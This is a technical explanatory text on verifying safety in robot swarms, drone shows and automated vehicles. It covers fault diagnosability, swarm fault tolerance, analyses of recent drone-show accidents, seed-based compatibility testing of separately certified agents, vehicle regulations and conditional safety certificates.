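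Checking pairs can also miss dangers that appear only when a third drone is present. Suppose drone B is in a narrow corridor between A and C, and both are approaching. Each pair is safe because B can move away from either drone alone, but when all three meet, B has nowhere to go, much like car M between two merging cars. Farooq and Iqbal's statistical model includes the influence of a third drone, but only as an average over the simulated missions. If such encounters were rare or absent in those missions, the calculated risk will be too low.

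A team of three drones was small enough to check as a whole. That check gave a collision probability of 0.10%, and adding up the probabilities for each pair gave 0.12%, so the pairwise method missed nothing significant on this open grid. A narrow corridor would be a harder test.

Deadlock is a clearer case, because adding up the results for pairs gives no limit on it. If drone A waits for B, B for C, and C for A, none of them ever moves. Removing any one drone lets the other two continue, so checking pairs in isolation would not find the deadlock.

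## Faulty robots in swarms and drone shows

The proofs about stopping distances, collision filters and platoons hold only while brakes, sensors and radios work within stated limits. Anyone who relies on such a proof also needs evidence that the robots will detect a failed part in time.

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures. A fault is a defect, such as a broken wire in a laser scanner. It can cause an error, which is an incorrect internal state, such as a map that shows free space where there is a crate. An error can lead to a failure, which is incorrect behaviour, such as driving into the crate. Fault detection should work before a failure occurs. For a team, one robot's failure is a fault, which the other robots may or may not be able to tolerate.

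### Faults that leave no trace

To verify fault detection before robots cooperate, an engineer has to show that the robots' faults are diagnosable. A fault is diagnosable if, within a bounded time after it occurs, the detection program receives data that a healthy robot could not have produced. This data can include sensor readings, commands and messages.

Some faults do not meet this condition. Suppose a program monitors the speed of a robot that is cruising along an empty lane:

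- Working brakes: 2 m/s, 2 m/s, 2 m/s, 2 m/s …
- Broken brakes: 2 m/s, 2 m/s, 2 m/s, 2 m/s …

The two lines are identical, so any program must give the same result for both. It either misses the broken brakes or raises a false alarm about the working ones, and more computing power would not help. The monitors that Mitsch and Platzer derive from a verified model have the same limitation. They detect worn brakes only when the robot brakes and slows down less than it should, possibly in an emergency. A designer can make the fault diagnosable by adding a brake-pressure sensor or by having the robot brake briefly once a minute, which limits the delay to about a minute.

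A model checker can test whether a fault is diagnosable if the model has finitely many states. It explores two copies of the robot together, one healthy and one with the fault, and allows only steps that produce the same observations in both. If the two copies can continue this way forever, the fault is not diagnosable, and the run is a counterexample. Otherwise, the longest such run gives the maximum detection delay. The checker has to examine about as many pairs of states as two cooperating robots have joint states.

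The result holds only for faults included in the model and for exact observations. Real sensor readings are noisy, so a healthy robot and a faulty one can produce overlapping readings, and the designer gets a detection rate and a false-alarm rate instead of a guarantee.

### A stuck robot that keeps signalling

Winfield and Nembrini pointed out in *Safety in Numbers* that researchers often assert that swarms are robust to faults but less often support this with evidence. Swarms seem robust because their members can replace each other. Bjerknes and Winfield tested this robustness in *On Fault Tolerance and Scalability of Swarm Robotic Systems*, using ten small wheeled robots that had to move as a group towards an infrared beacon.

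The robots used a modified version of the alpha algorithm, which Kouvaros and Lomuscio later examined by model checking. Each robot steers away from anything close by. After 2.5 seconds without having to do so, it turns towards the centre of the swarm, which it estimates from the other robots' infrared flashes. Robots that detect the beacon keep slightly more distance from their neighbours than robots in the shadow of others do, which moves the whole swarm towards the beacon. At least five robots have to take part, because no single robot can sense the beacon's direction.

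Bjerknes and Winfield then deliberately caused failures and measured how long the rest of the swarm took to get away from the failed robots. They ran ten trials for each case:

| What failed | Mean time to leave the failed robots behind |
|---|---|
| Nothing (time to move the same distance) | 328 s |
| One robot, completely | 387 s |
| Two robots, completely | 453 s |
| The motors of one robot | 879 s |
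| The motors of two robots | 1,279 s, but the swarm reached the beacon in only six of ten trials |

A robot that fails completely becomes an obstacle, and the others drive around it. A robot whose motors have failed still flashes, so its neighbours keep including it in their estimate of the swarm's centre and turn back towards it. This holds the swarm in place. In one trial, a healthy robot stayed behind with the failed one after the others had escaped.

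One robot that failed completely delayed the swarm by 59 seconds, which could be chance because times varied a lot between trials. A robot with failed motors delayed it by 551 seconds, a difference too large to dismiss as chance.

Partial failure was therefore worse than complete failure, even though more of the robot still worked. The swarm stopped making progress, which is a liveness failure, without any robot having to break a safety rule. Checking that every robot ranks collision avoidance first would not have revealed the problem.

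### Why more robots made the swarm less reliable

Bjerknes and Winfield calculated the probability that at least *k* of *N* robots still work after a time *t*:

P(k, N, t) = Σᵢ₌ₖᴺ C(N, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ⁱ, with p = e^(−t/M)

Here p is the probability that one robot still works, M is its mean time before failure, and C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i robots from N. M is set to eight hours, a figure from a two-year study of 13 robots. If the swarm needs only five of its ten robots, its reliability starts to fall rapidly after about 100 minutes.

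This formula suggests that adding robots would help, but it leaves out the time the swarm loses to each failed robot. A swarm of *N* robots has a diameter proportional to √N and moves at a speed proportional to 1/√N. The time it needs to leave a failed robot behind is therefore proportional to *N*. From the measured 879 seconds for ten robots, Bjerknes and Winfield estimated 87.9 seconds per robot in the swarm. They also assumed that the swarm can cope as long as at least 90% of its robots work. Their formula then gives the following results:

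| Robots | Time to leave a failed robot behind | Failures the swarm can absorb | Probability that no more than this many fail in that time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 15 minutes | 1 | 97% |
| 20 | 29 minutes | 2 | 89% |
| 40 | 59 minutes | 4 | 51% |
| 100 | 2 hours 27 minutes | 10 | Less than 0.1% |

Doubling the size of the swarm doubles the number of failures it can absorb. But it also doubles the number of robots that can fail and the time during which they can fail, so about four times as many failures are likely. Above roughly 35 robots, the expected number of failures exceeds the number the swarm can absorb. If the robots last 24 hours instead of eight, the swarm size at which reliability is 90% rises from 20 robots to 70.

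The exact figures are uncertain because the 90% rule comes from trials with only ten robots, and the model assumes every failure is the worst kind, in which a robot's motors stop but it keeps signalling. The argument about growth is more robust, since it assumes only that a swarm recovers more slowly as it gets bigger. *Exogenous Fault Detection in Swarm Robotic Systems* (Millard, 2016) likewise concludes that adding robots cannot solve the problems that partial failures cause, and that swarms need a way to actively deal with failed members.

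### Self-diagnosis and detection by neighbours

A robot that diagnoses itself can compare the commands it gave with its own measurements. However, a fault can also disable the diagnosis, and some faults do not show up in the robot's measurements. For example, if its wheels spin on a slippery floor, the robot measures normal wheel rotation while standing still. Neighbouring robots can detect that it is not moving, but not whether it was supposed to move.

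In *From Fireflies to Fault-Tolerant Swarms of Robots*, Christensen, O'Grady and Dorigo describe a way for robots to detect failed neighbours, inspired by fireflies. Each robot flashes its lights in sync with the robots around it, and its neighbours treat it as failed if it stops flashing. The paper reports that the method detected failed robots correctly and promptly, both on real robots and in simulation.

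This method suits complete failures, but it could miss a robot that keeps flashing after its motors fail, which is the more harmful fault. Combining it with self-diagnosis would help, because a robot that detects its own motor failure can switch off its signals. In Bjerknes and Winfield's swarm, this would turn a partial failure into a complete one and reduce the average delay from 551 seconds to about 59.

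Neighbours can also judge a robot by its movements. In Millard's approach, robots simulate what their neighbours should be doing and compare this with what they observe. Even healthy robots gradually drift from these predictions, so the simulation needs regular corrections. *Generic, scalable and decentralized fault detection for robot swarms* (Tarapore, Christensen and Timmis, 2017) instead uses features of the robots' behaviour. Robots that look for a member behaving differently from the rest will miss a fault that affects all of them in the same way.

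A further problem is that robots relying on cameras cannot reliably recognise a stuck neighbour while driving, because their own motion changes what they see. A healthy neighbour driving alongside appears to stand still, and a stuck one appears to move away. Shefi, Ayali and Kaminka (2025), in *Bugs with Features*, solve this by having each robot stop at intervals, as locusts do. In their simulations, a robot stops for about 0.6 seconds, watches its neighbours, and then drives for one to two seconds. It classes a neighbour as faulty if that neighbour stays motionless for as long as it is visible during the stop.

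The drawback is false alarms, because two healthy robots that stop at the same time can each classify the other as faulty. When 8 of 40 simulated robots were stuck and the others avoided every suspect, the swarm split into groups that moved in different directions. Shefi and colleagues therefore have each robot treat a suspect as faulty only half the time, at random. With this rule, the healthy robots kept a common direction almost as well as they did with perfect detection.

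Their method can take about three seconds to respond. If a robot fails just after a neighbour has seen it move, the neighbour keeps treating it as healthy until the stop after the next drive. This delay hardly matters for robots the size and speed of young locusts, but a warehouse robot moving at 2 metres per second would travel about 6 metres in that time.

### Faults that come and go

Intermittent faults are harder to catch because the evidence disappears. *Proactive-reactive detection and mitigation of intermittent faults in robot swarms* (Oğuz, Garone and colleagues, 2025) studies them in simulated formations that follow a leader. Most robots receive position data from two "parents" closer to the leader. Before any fault occurs, each robot also sets up backup paths through other robots. It then uses a statistical test to compare a parent's data with the data from the backups. If the test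 indicates a fault for at least half of the backup paths, the robot switches to a backup until the data stabilise.

Detection was least reliable when faults were rare. With one faulty parent, little radio noise and a 1% fault probability, the method detected about 27% of faults and had a false-alarm rate of 33%, so an alarm was less likely during a fault than without one. In 1,000 checks with ten faults, these rates would produce about three correct alarms and 327 false ones. When the fault probability was 35%, the method detected about 75% of faults and the false-alarm rate fell to about 10%. With two faulty parents, detection reached 90% at a fault probability of about 20%.

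Oğuz and colleagues also simulated 200 robots with two faulty parents each. Without fault detection, almost no robots were still in formation after 25 seconds. With fault detection, nearly all robots held their places while the fault probability was 10%. When the probability then rose to 35% for 20 seconds, the swarm lost about half its members, and little more than 30 robots remained in formation at the end.

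The paper attributes the losses during the burst to the number of undetected faults, but its own example does not support this. In that example, undetected faults fall from 4 per 100 opportunities before the burst to 3.5 during it, because the share of faults detected is assumed to rise from 60% to 90%. The paper also explains, more convincingly, that each undetected fault permanently adds to a robot's position error, so even a low rate eventually pushes robots out of formation. The method assumes that the leader has no faults and that at least one path to it is sound.

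Engineers have more time to deal with faults caused by gradual wear. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025) proposes resolving them before they hinder the swarm. In almost all the cases tested, this performed as well as or better than waiting for a failure.

### What half a second of delay costs

If a robot moving at 2 m/s needs up to 0.5 seconds to detect a fault and start braking, it can travel one metre before it slows. A proof that it won't collide must add that metre to the required separation. If the robot then brakes at 2 m/s², it needs another metre to stop, so the delay doubles its stopping distance. If two such robots approach each other and neither brakes until it detects the fault, the delay adds two metres to the required separation.

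One metre is enough only if the robot keeps a constant speed during the half-second delay. If the fault makes the motor accelerate the robot at 1 m/s², the robot covers 1.125 metres in that time and reaches 2.5 m/s. It then needs another 1.56 metres to stop, so the total is almost 2.7 metres instead of two.

The proof needs the maximum delay, but a detector that finds only a percentage of faults may not have one. Suppose it runs every half second and finds 90% of the remaining faults each time. After three checks, it has missed one fault in 1,000, and the robot has travelled three metres. This calculation also assumes the checks are independent, but a dusty scanner may give the same misleading reading every time.

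Designers can often shorten the delay by requiring less evidence for an alarm, but this causes more false alarms. In a team, a robot that brakes because of a false alarm becomes an obstacle to the others.

### The Vivid Sydney failure

Bjerknes and Winfield model robot failures as independent, but interference or wind can affect many robots at once. On 25 May 2026, 89 of about 1,000 drones came down during a Vivid Sydney festival show above Cockle Bay. The Nightly's *Vivid Sydney drone shows cancelled after Cockle Bay crash* (2026) reports that 83 fell into the harbour and six landed on nearby ground and structures, including a bridge. No one was injured. If each drone had an independent 1% chance of failing, about ten losses would be normal and 89 would be practically impossible, so a common cause is far more likely.

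The operator, Skymagic, blamed "an unforeseen change in the radio frequency environment occurring after take-off" in a statement quoted in Australian Aviation's *Earth-Bound*. The company said this made the positions of some drones less accurate, and those drones automatically began to land. According to a longer version of the statement in Bored Panda's *Sydney Drone Show Disaster Caught On Video As Nearly 90 Drones Plummet*, the pilots then ordered the fleet to stop in the air, assessed the situation and sent the unaffected drones home.

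Australia's accident investigator, the ATSB (2026), had not confirmed this account when it opened its investigation. It gave no cause, but classified the accident under "Datalink" and "Collision with terrain". It expected to finish in the fourth quarter of 2026 and appears not to have published a final report by early December.

ATSB's earlier report *Control issues and ditching involving RPA swarm of 500 Damoda Newton 2.2* explains why a radio problem can affect a drone's position. The drones in that show, held in Melbourne in 2023, combined satellite signals with corrections from a ground station, which improved their accuracy from several metres to centimetres. They flew as little as 1.5 metres apart and had no sensors for avoiding each other. If Skymagic's drones work in a similar way, losing the corrections would leave them with errors larger than the gaps between them.

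Skymagic says that it had rehearsed the show and that the system reacted safely during pre-flight checks. If its explanation is correct, a scan for interference before take-off could not have caught the problem, because the radio environment changed later. Checking how the drones respond when they lose accurate positions could still have revealed the consequences. An operator can simulate that loss at every moment of the show and calculate where the affected drones would come down, without having to predict what will cause the loss.

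### Checks that missed the wind and a wrong boundary

In Melbourne, the operator lost 427 of its 500 drones because the wind was too strong. A scan for interference had found nothing unusual, and eight minutes before launch every drone had a precise position. The crew had measured wind of up to 14 knots on the ground, below the drones' limit of 15.6. The pilot remarked that they had not tested the wind at the height of the show, where it turned out to be more than twice the limit. A test flight with one drone could have revealed this, and the operator has since introduced such flights.

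Monitoring during the flight also gave the pilots a chance to stop. The control software estimated the wind speed from the drones' tilt and motor speed and displayed it. But the pilots did not know about this display, and the software raised no alarm when the wind exceeded the limit. About 15 seconds after take-off, the software reported 45 drones out of position. The swarm was still above the launch site, yet more than a minute passed before the pilot's command to hold position reached it. The pilot's first attempt to send the command failed because the pilot had not selected any drones.

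A simple check would also have shown a flaw in one of the position warnings. The warning appeared only when a drone was more than 0.8 metres from its target, so two drones 1.5 metres apart could each drift 0.75 metres towards the other and collide without triggering it.

Other accidents have causes that exist before take-off. FOX 35 Orlando's *Orlando drone show errors led to Lake Eola crash* (2026) summarises the official report on a 2024 show in which a drone seriously injured a seven-year-old boy. The flight area was 59 feet out of place, and the pilot had not updated the drones' virtual boundary. A program could have compared both with the approved plan before launch.

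### Proving the monitor and the fallback

Checks before take-off can verify how robots will respond to a fault, but only a runtime monitor can detect one. Mejias and Roberts, who research autonomous aircraft and robotics, argue on ScienceAlert that industry and regulators discuss how robots respond to failures far less than how to prevent them.

A proof has to connect the monitor to the fallback, the behaviour that takes over after an alarm. Suppose the monitor raises an alarm within a time δ of every listed fault, and the fallback keeps the robot safe when it starts from any state the robot could reach during δ. Then the robot stays safe after any of these faults, provided it was safe until the alarm. This resembles Colledanchise and Ögren's theorem about safety branches, with a margin for the robot's movement during the detection delay.

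Mitsch and Platzer's method already proves that a monitor tests the intended condition correctly. The condition must be a safety property, so a monitor can check "the robot answers within two seconds" but not "the robot eventually answers". Yang and Parasuraman's exchange loop has no such deadline, which is why one silent robot can stop the entire team. The monitor should run alongside the safety-first hierarchy instead of below collision avoidance, where a strict gate could stop it from running.

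The fallback must not depend on the part that has failed. A drone cannot reliably fly home if it does not know where it is, and it cannot hold position in wind that is too strong for its motors, as in Melbourne. Switching off the motors always works, but the drone keeps moving sideways as it falls. Ignoring air resistance, a fall from 120 metres takes about five seconds, so a drone that is switched off as it crosses the boundary at 10 metres per second could land 50 metres outside. An operator has to include this distance in the area closed to the public.

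A fallback that is safe for one drone may also be dangerous for a fleet. The Melbourne drones could return to the launch site individually, but ordering all 500 back at once would probably have caused many collisions. An engineer can check the drones in pairs, as Farooq and Iqbal did, instead of examining every combination of failures. A fleet of 1,000 drones has 499,500 pairs. If no pair can collide at any moment, whether each drone is continuing, holding position or landing, the fleet is safe however many drones fail together. This works for show drones because they follow fixed paths and do not react to each other.

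The check would fail for drones 1.5 metres apart whose positions are known only to within several metres. The operator could still try to prove that every drone comes down inside the closed area. Skymagic says no drone left its safety boundary in Sydney, but a nearby worker told reporters of hearing drones smash onto a concrete marina 10 to 20 metres away.

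## Robots certified separately by different developers

The operator of a drone show can check every pair of flight paths because it planned them all. A warehouse that buys robots from several companies cannot check their interactions this way, because each company keeps its software confidential. Each company can verify its own robot under assumptions about the others and test it with copies of itself, but robots from different companies may not operate together until they are in the warehouse.

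Self-driving cars raise the same problem. As many as 26 companies have permits to test automated vehicles on California's public roads, according to Li and colleagues at ETH Zurich (a different group from the developers of Verse). Their October 2026 paper, *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems*, examines when agents that developers tested separately can safely meet.

One solution is to impose the same rules on everyone, as aviation does with its protocol for resolving conflicts between aircraft. Li and colleagues consider this unrealistic when designs are confidential and regulators have no right to approve them in advance. They propose that a regulator publish a few reference agents, called the seed. Each developer would then test its agent only against the seed. The difficulty is deciding which results should count as a pass.

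### Points that must stay within a metre

Li and colleagues first treat agents as points in a plane. A group of points is safe if no two are more than a fixed distance apart, say one metre. The regulator publishes one seed point, and each developer places another point without consulting the others.

Every point within a metre of the seed is safe with the seed. But one developer may choose a point a metre to its left and another a point a metre to its right, leaving the two points two metres apart.

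A developer who wants to be safe with everyone must choose exactly the same spot as the seed. If they move half a metre to the right, another developer's point one metre to the left of the seed is 1.5 metres from theirs.

Now suppose the regulator adds a second seed point, one metre to the right of the first. The point on the far left no longer passes, because it is two metres from the new seed point. The spot halfway between the two seed points is now safe with every point that passes, since they are all within 0.87 metres of it. Adding the second seed point therefore means that fewer points pass the test, but more are safe with every point that passes. With three seed points at the corners of a triangle with one-metre sides, any two points that pass are safe with each other.

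The same ideas apply to robots and cars:

- A *seed* is the set of reference agents that the regulator publishes.
- A *compatible set* is a set of agents that behave acceptably in every combination, including combinations with several copies of the same agent. The seed itself must be a compatible set.
- A *seed-compatible agent* forms a compatible set together with the seed.
- A *future-proof agent* can join any compatible set that contains the seed without making it incompatible.

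The regulator decides what "acceptably" means. It can require that agents reach their goals within a time limit as well as avoid collisions.

### When passing against the seed is enough

A compatible set is *maximal* if adding any other agent would make it incompatible. Li and colleagues compare maximal sets to conventions. Cars are safe together if they all drive on the left or all drive on the right, but a car from one group cannot safely join the other.

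They prove in their first theorem that seed-compatible agents are all safe together only if exactly one maximal compatible set contains the seed. The proof starts with the seed and one seed-compatible agent, then adds agents for as long as the set stays compatible. The result is a maximal set, so every seed-compatible agent belongs to at least one maximal set that contains the seed. If there is only one such set, all seed-compatible agents are in it and are safe together.

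If there are two such sets, M and N, then N has a member that M lacks. This agent and all the members of M are seed-compatible. If every combination of seed-compatible agents were safe, this agent could be added to M, which is impossible because M is maximal. So some combination of seed-compatible agents is unsafe.

By the second theorem, an agent is future-proof exactly when it belongs to every maximal compatible set that contains the seed. A future-proof agent can, by definition, join each of these sets, and no outsider can join a maximal set, so the agent must already be a member. Conversely, suppose an agent belongs to all of them. Any compatible set that contains the seed can grow into a maximal one, which includes this agent. Removing members never makes a compatible set incompatible, so the agent can join the original set too.

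It follows that all future-proof agents are safe with each other, even though their developers never tested them together.

Adding agents to a seed never reduces the number of future-proof agents. Every maximal set that contains the larger seed also contains the smaller one, so a future-proof agent never has to belong to more sets than before. This is why the second point in the plane helped. Each new seed agent rules out some conventions, so developers have fewer to allow for.

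### Two cars that pass and then collide

Li and colleagues apply the theory to cars that follow one another in a single lane. All the cars have the same speed v and the same gap to the car ahead. They differ only in their reaction time τ and braking rate b, so each needs a distance of

vτ + v²/(2b)

to stop. In the test, the car in front brakes as hard as it can, and the tester records the smallest gap between it and the car behind.

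In this example with invented numbers, cars drive at 20 metres per second with gaps of 10 metres. The seed is a single car that reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 6.25 m/s², so it stops within 34 metres. Two developers submit cars that each react in 0.5 seconds. Car A brakes at 6.5 m/s² and needs 40.8 metres to stop, while car B brakes at 8 m/s² and needs 35 metres.

| Car in front | Car behind | Smallest gap |
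|---|---|---|
| Seed | A | 1.2 m |
| A | Seed | 6.8 m |
| A | Copy of A | 0 m |
| Seed | B | 6.4 m |
| B | Seed | 1.0 m |
| B | Copy of B | 0 m |
| A | B | 5.7 m |
| B | A | Collision |

A gap of zero still counts as safe, so both cars pass all the tests their developers can carry out. When A follows B, however, B stops after 25 metres. With the 10-metre gap, A has 35 metres in which to stop, but it needs 40.8. It hits B after 2.2 seconds, while moving about 6.6 metres per second faster than B.

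The slow-reacting car was safe behind the seed because the seed brakes gently, and B could brake hard in front of the seed without harm because the seed reacts quickly. Neither car has the quality of the seed that made the other safe.

The two cars belong to different conventions. A is safe among cars that brake at up to 6.5 m/s² and stop within 40.8 metres, while B is safe among cars that brake at up to 8 m/s² and stop within 35 metres. If the regulator adds A to the seed, B no longer passes, and every car that does pass is safe with all the others. If the regulator adds B instead, A no longer passes, and the passing cars are again all safe with each other. The regulator can therefore prevent the collision by adding either car.

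With the original seed, a future-proof car must suit every possible convention. It may brake no harder than 6.25 m/s². If no car can brake harder than 8 m/s², a future-proof car must also stop within 35 metres, the distance available to it when the car ahead brakes that hard. Neither A nor B is future-proof, because both brake harder than the seed.

A written rule would work just as well in this example. Loos and colleagues' proof for motorway traffic also depends on limits for the weakest and strongest brakes. A seed is more useful when the behaviour is too complicated for anyone to state its limits as numbers.

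Wear can create the same conflict between two cars of the same model. If wear reduces B's maximum braking from 8 to 6.5 m/s², B becomes identical to A and would hit a new B in front of it. The theorems still hold, but they treat the worn car as a different agent, which the developer would also have to test.

### Why a test should record more than pass or fail

In the braking example, the measured gaps are enough to identify every future-proof car. When a car follows a copy of itself, the gap shrinks by two metres for every 0.1 seconds of delay, so its reaction time can be calculated from that gap. How hard it brakes can then be calculated from its gaps in front of and behind the seed.

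The regulator can therefore set stricter limits than "no collision". When the seed follows the new car, the smallest gap must be at least 8 metres, as it is when the seed follows a copy of itself. This ensures the new car brakes no harder than the seed. When the new car follows the seed, the gap must be at least 7 metres, which ensures the new car stops within 35 metres. A and B fail both conditions.

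If the tester records only whether a collision occurred, this is impossible. A, B and every future-proof car have the same record, "no collision", in every test, so any rule that accepts a future-proof car also accepts A. A rule that never accepts a dangerous car would have to reject every future-proof car, even an exact copy of the seed.

Recording whole trajectories instead of just a pass or fail can make it easier to tell agents apart, and never makes it harder. But two programs may behave identically whenever they meet the seed and differ only when they meet each other. No test against the seed alone can distinguish such programs, however detailed the recording.

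### Warehouse robots that yield to different sides

In Li and colleagues' second example, robots deliver goods in a simulated warehouse. The floor is a grid, and at each step a robot moves to the neighbouring square that brings it closest to its goal, unless it has to yield. A robot yields if another robot that is still working is in its yielding zone, which can be any combination of eight nearby squares. The robots differ only in these zones, so there are 2⁸ = 256 possible yielding rules. To avoid deadlocks, a robot yields for one, two or three steps, chosen at random, and then moves to a free square.

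Each robot's program puts yielding before progress, which is the basic form of a safety-first hierarchy. Li and colleagues tested the programs on 360 sets of delivery tasks, using four to six robots on three maps with corridors. They counted a combination as acceptable if no robots collided and all reached their goals within a time limit.

Only 38 of the 256 rules were safe when every robot followed the same rule. Of these, 18 yield to the left, 16 yield to the right and four yield to both sides. The 38 rules form 96 maximal compatible sets. Most of these sets contain two rules, and the largest contains five. A warehouse that accepted every robot proven to work with copies of itself would therefore probably end up with robots that do not work together.

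Robots that yield to opposite sides can collide or block each other at a crossing. Suppose robot A arrives from the south and robot B from the east, so B is on A's right and A is on B's left. If both yield to the left, B stops and A continues. If A yields only to the left and B only to the right, neither stops and they collide. If their rules are swapped, both stop and wait. Li and colleagues conclude that a collision between the two kinds of robot is unavoidable. Of the 703 possible pairs among the 38 rules, 288 combine a rule for yielding only to the left with one for yielding only to the right, so about 41% of pairs conflict for this reason alone.

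The choice of seed agents had a large effect on how many robots were future-proof. Li and colleagues used robot 5, a member of the set of five, as the only seed agent. Six maximal sets contain robot 5, but they have no other member in common, so only robot 5 was future-proof. Adding robot 2 as a seed left two maximal sets and made only robots 2 and 5 future-proof. Adding robot 1 instead left only the set of five, which settled the convention and made all five robots future-proof.

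The warehouse tests recorded only whether robots collided or ran out of time. As in the braking example, such a test cannot safely accept any robot while several maximal sets contain the seed. The regulator would need to record trajectories or choose a seed that leaves only one convention.

The exact numbers apply only to these maps and to groups of up to six robots. Li and colleagues also note that the numbers could change because the robots move partly at random. The conflict at the crossing is the more reliable finding because it does not depend on chance.

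### Choosing a seed while designs keep changing

Li and colleagues do not provide a method for choosing a good seed. In the braking example, a formula describes the future-proof cars, and in the warehouse a computer could examine all 256 rules. Neither approach works for real driving software, because there are far too many possible programs. Practical tests would have to approximate the set of future-proof agents and reject some safe ones. It is not yet known how much variety irrelevant to safety such tests would exclude, or how much computing they would take.

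New technology also causes a problem because the theory assumes a fixed list of possible agents. Suppose car C brakes like the seed at 6.25 m/s² but reacts in 0.15 seconds, so it needs 35 metres to stop. It is future-proof as long as no car brakes harder than 8 m/s². Then another developer invents brakes that reach 8.3 m/s². A car with these brakes stops after 24.1 metres, which leaves the car behind 34.1 metres to stop. That is enough for the seed but not for C. Although C has not changed, the regulator could not then add the new car to the seed without making C unsafe.

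Li and colleagues suggest enlarging the seed to counter this effect. If the regulator had added B earlier, the convention would already have excluded brakes stronger than 8 m/s². But the convention would then never allow the stronger brakes, even if they are useful in emergencies.

Software changes much faster than brake hardware. Li and colleagues point out that a single update can change two million vehicles overnight. If the update changes how the vehicles brake or yield, they count as new agents under the theory, and earlier test results no longer apply.

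### What regulations require of each vehicle

Li and colleagues regard *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) as an existing form of seed-based testing. It covers automated lane keeping systems, which steer a vehicle and control its speed for long periods without a driver's input. Authorities approve each type of vehicle separately, but every system must cope with the same scripted manoeuvres, such as another car cutting in.

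The regulation does not expect a system to avoid every collision. According to *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, a publication of the European Commission's research centre, two models separate situations in which the system must avoid an accident from those in which an accident is unpreventable. For a car that cuts in at a lower speed, the regulation gives a formula. The system must avoid a collision if the time until impact is more than

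v/(2 × 6 m/s²) + 0.35 s

where v is the difference in speed. This allows 0.35 seconds to react and then assumes braking at 6 m/s². If the automated vehicle drives at 60 km/h and the other car cuts in at 40, the limit is 0.81 seconds, or a distance of about 4.5 metres. The other car's sideways movement must also have been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, and the formula assumes that the car keeps its forward speed.

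In a single lane, the regulation comes fairly close to ensuring joint safety. It requires a system to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead even if that vehicle brakes as hard as it can. If every system does this for every possible vehicle ahead, the whole line is safe. The minimum distances are also generous. At 60 km/h, an automated car must stay 26.7 metres behind the vehicle ahead, while Car A would need only about 12.3 metres to stop safely behind B. A large gap can therefore make a conflict between two conventions harmless.

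The rules for lane changes leave a gap between the duties of two approved cars. At 60 km/h, a car may move in front of an equally fast one if it leaves at least 16.7 metres, the distance the other car travels in one second. This is 10 metres less than the minimum following distance, which the car behind may restore gradually, without harsh braking. In the meantime, the specific requirement to avoid a collision if the car in front brakes fully does not apply, because that car has just cut in. Under a general rule, the car behind must still avoid any collision it can safely avoid, and 16.7 metres would be enough for A and B. But no specific rule ensures that this distance is enough for every pair of approved cars.

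The regulation does address string instability, one effect that appears only in a line of vehicles. Each vehicle amplifies the speed changes of the one ahead. If each brakes 5% harder than the vehicle in front of it, the eleventh vehicle brakes about 63% harder than the first. The regulation requires a system to use strategies that aim to address this effect when it restores its following distance, but it sets no limit that a test could measure.

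In June 2026, a UN forum approved rules for fully automated driving, which UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) describes as the first global regulations of their kind. The rules had not entered into force by early December. A notification from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives the parties to one of the two underlying agreements six months to object, and the regulation counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them do.

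According to a UN session report on GlobalAutoRegs' *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations*, the new rules rely more on a safety management system, a safety case and in-service monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for its intended use. It could help with joint safety if developers include encounters between different automated vehicles. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* describes duties such as credible testing and continuous monitoring, but these apply to each manufacturer and its own system. Monitoring could reveal that two makes of car tend to collide with each other, but only after they meet on the road.

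According to the same article, countries under one of the agreements will accept vehicles approved in another member country without further checks. This makes compatibility more important, because cars from many developers will be able to share roads.

IEEE 2846-2022 (IEEE, 2022) deals more directly with other road users. It sets out a minimum list of assumptions about their reasonably foreseeable behaviour that developers must consider in their safety models. IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022) mentions methods to help check whether a model considers these assumptions. In an assume-guarantee contract, the standard would cover the assumption but not the guarantee. As Li and colleagues point out, it does not prescribe how the automated vehicle must behave or how to assess its conformity, and it does not ensure that vehicles that follow it are safe together.

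For example, the developers of A and B could both consider a vehicle ahead that brakes at 8 m/s². A's developer would then find that a gap of 10 metres is too short, but the standard would not determine whether A has to keep a larger gap, react faster or drive more slowly.

Electricity grids offer a comparison from outside transport. Solar installations and other small power sources must behave in prescribed ways when connected to the grid, and testers examine each device separately under the same grid conditions. Li and colleagues describe this as effective in practice, although it does not formally guarantee that the devices together keep the grid stable. Separate tests can be useful without proving joint safety, especially when engineers understand the shared system well and base the test conditions on that knowledge.

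### Certificates that robots compare when they meet

Developers can also postpone part of the safety check until the robots meet. Schneider and Trapp developed conditional safety certificates, often called ConSerts, for this purpose. Each certificate lists what a system guarantees and what it demands from other systems in return. Fraunhofer IESE's *ConSerts* explains that an ordinary certificate is not enough when systems form a group during operation, because developers cannot fully predict the group's structure and behaviour and so can hardly complete its safety case beforehand.

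A certificate can contain several guarantees of different strength, each with its own conditions. *WAP* (2021), a paper on digital safety certificates, explains that these conditions can refer to guarantees from other systems or to *runtime evidence*, information available only during operation. It also states that safety experts, independent organisations or authorities should issue a certificate only after a strict manual check of the safety argument.

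Two warehouse robots that approach each other at 2 metres per second could use certificates as follows. Both are like the example robot for Mitsch and colleagues' proofs, which needs a smaller gap if it can rely on the other robot to brake. Robot A's certificate could therefore contain two guarantees:

| What A guarantees | What A demands | What A checks during operation |
|---|---|---|
| It avoids a collision with a gap of 2.62 m. | B brakes at 2 m/s² and reacts within 0.1 s. | The radio link works. |
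| It does not hit B while moving if it keeps a gap of 3.61 m. | B never drives faster than 2 m/s. | No additional evidence |

Before A leaves the factory, experts check both rows. They have to show that A can keep each promise whenever the conditions are true, and their evidence could include a formal proof. They do not need to know which robots A will meet or how those robots work inside.

When A meets B, A's program compares its demands with B's guarantees and tests the radio link, but the robots do not repeat this proof. Fraunhofer IESE's *Overture* describes the logic as a combination of type systems, which help ensure that both sides refer to the same kind of quantity, and Boolean success trees, which combine conditions with operators such as "and" and "or". A can use the smaller gap if B guarantees braking at 2 m/s² and the radio works, but has to use the larger one if B guarantees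 only 1.5 m/s².

The same method works for machines other than robots. *Dynamic Risk Management in Cyber Physical Systems* (2024) illustrates it with a tractor and an attached implement from different manufacturers. In this example, the implement's manufacturer is responsible for its certificate and so does not have to inspect the design of every tractor.

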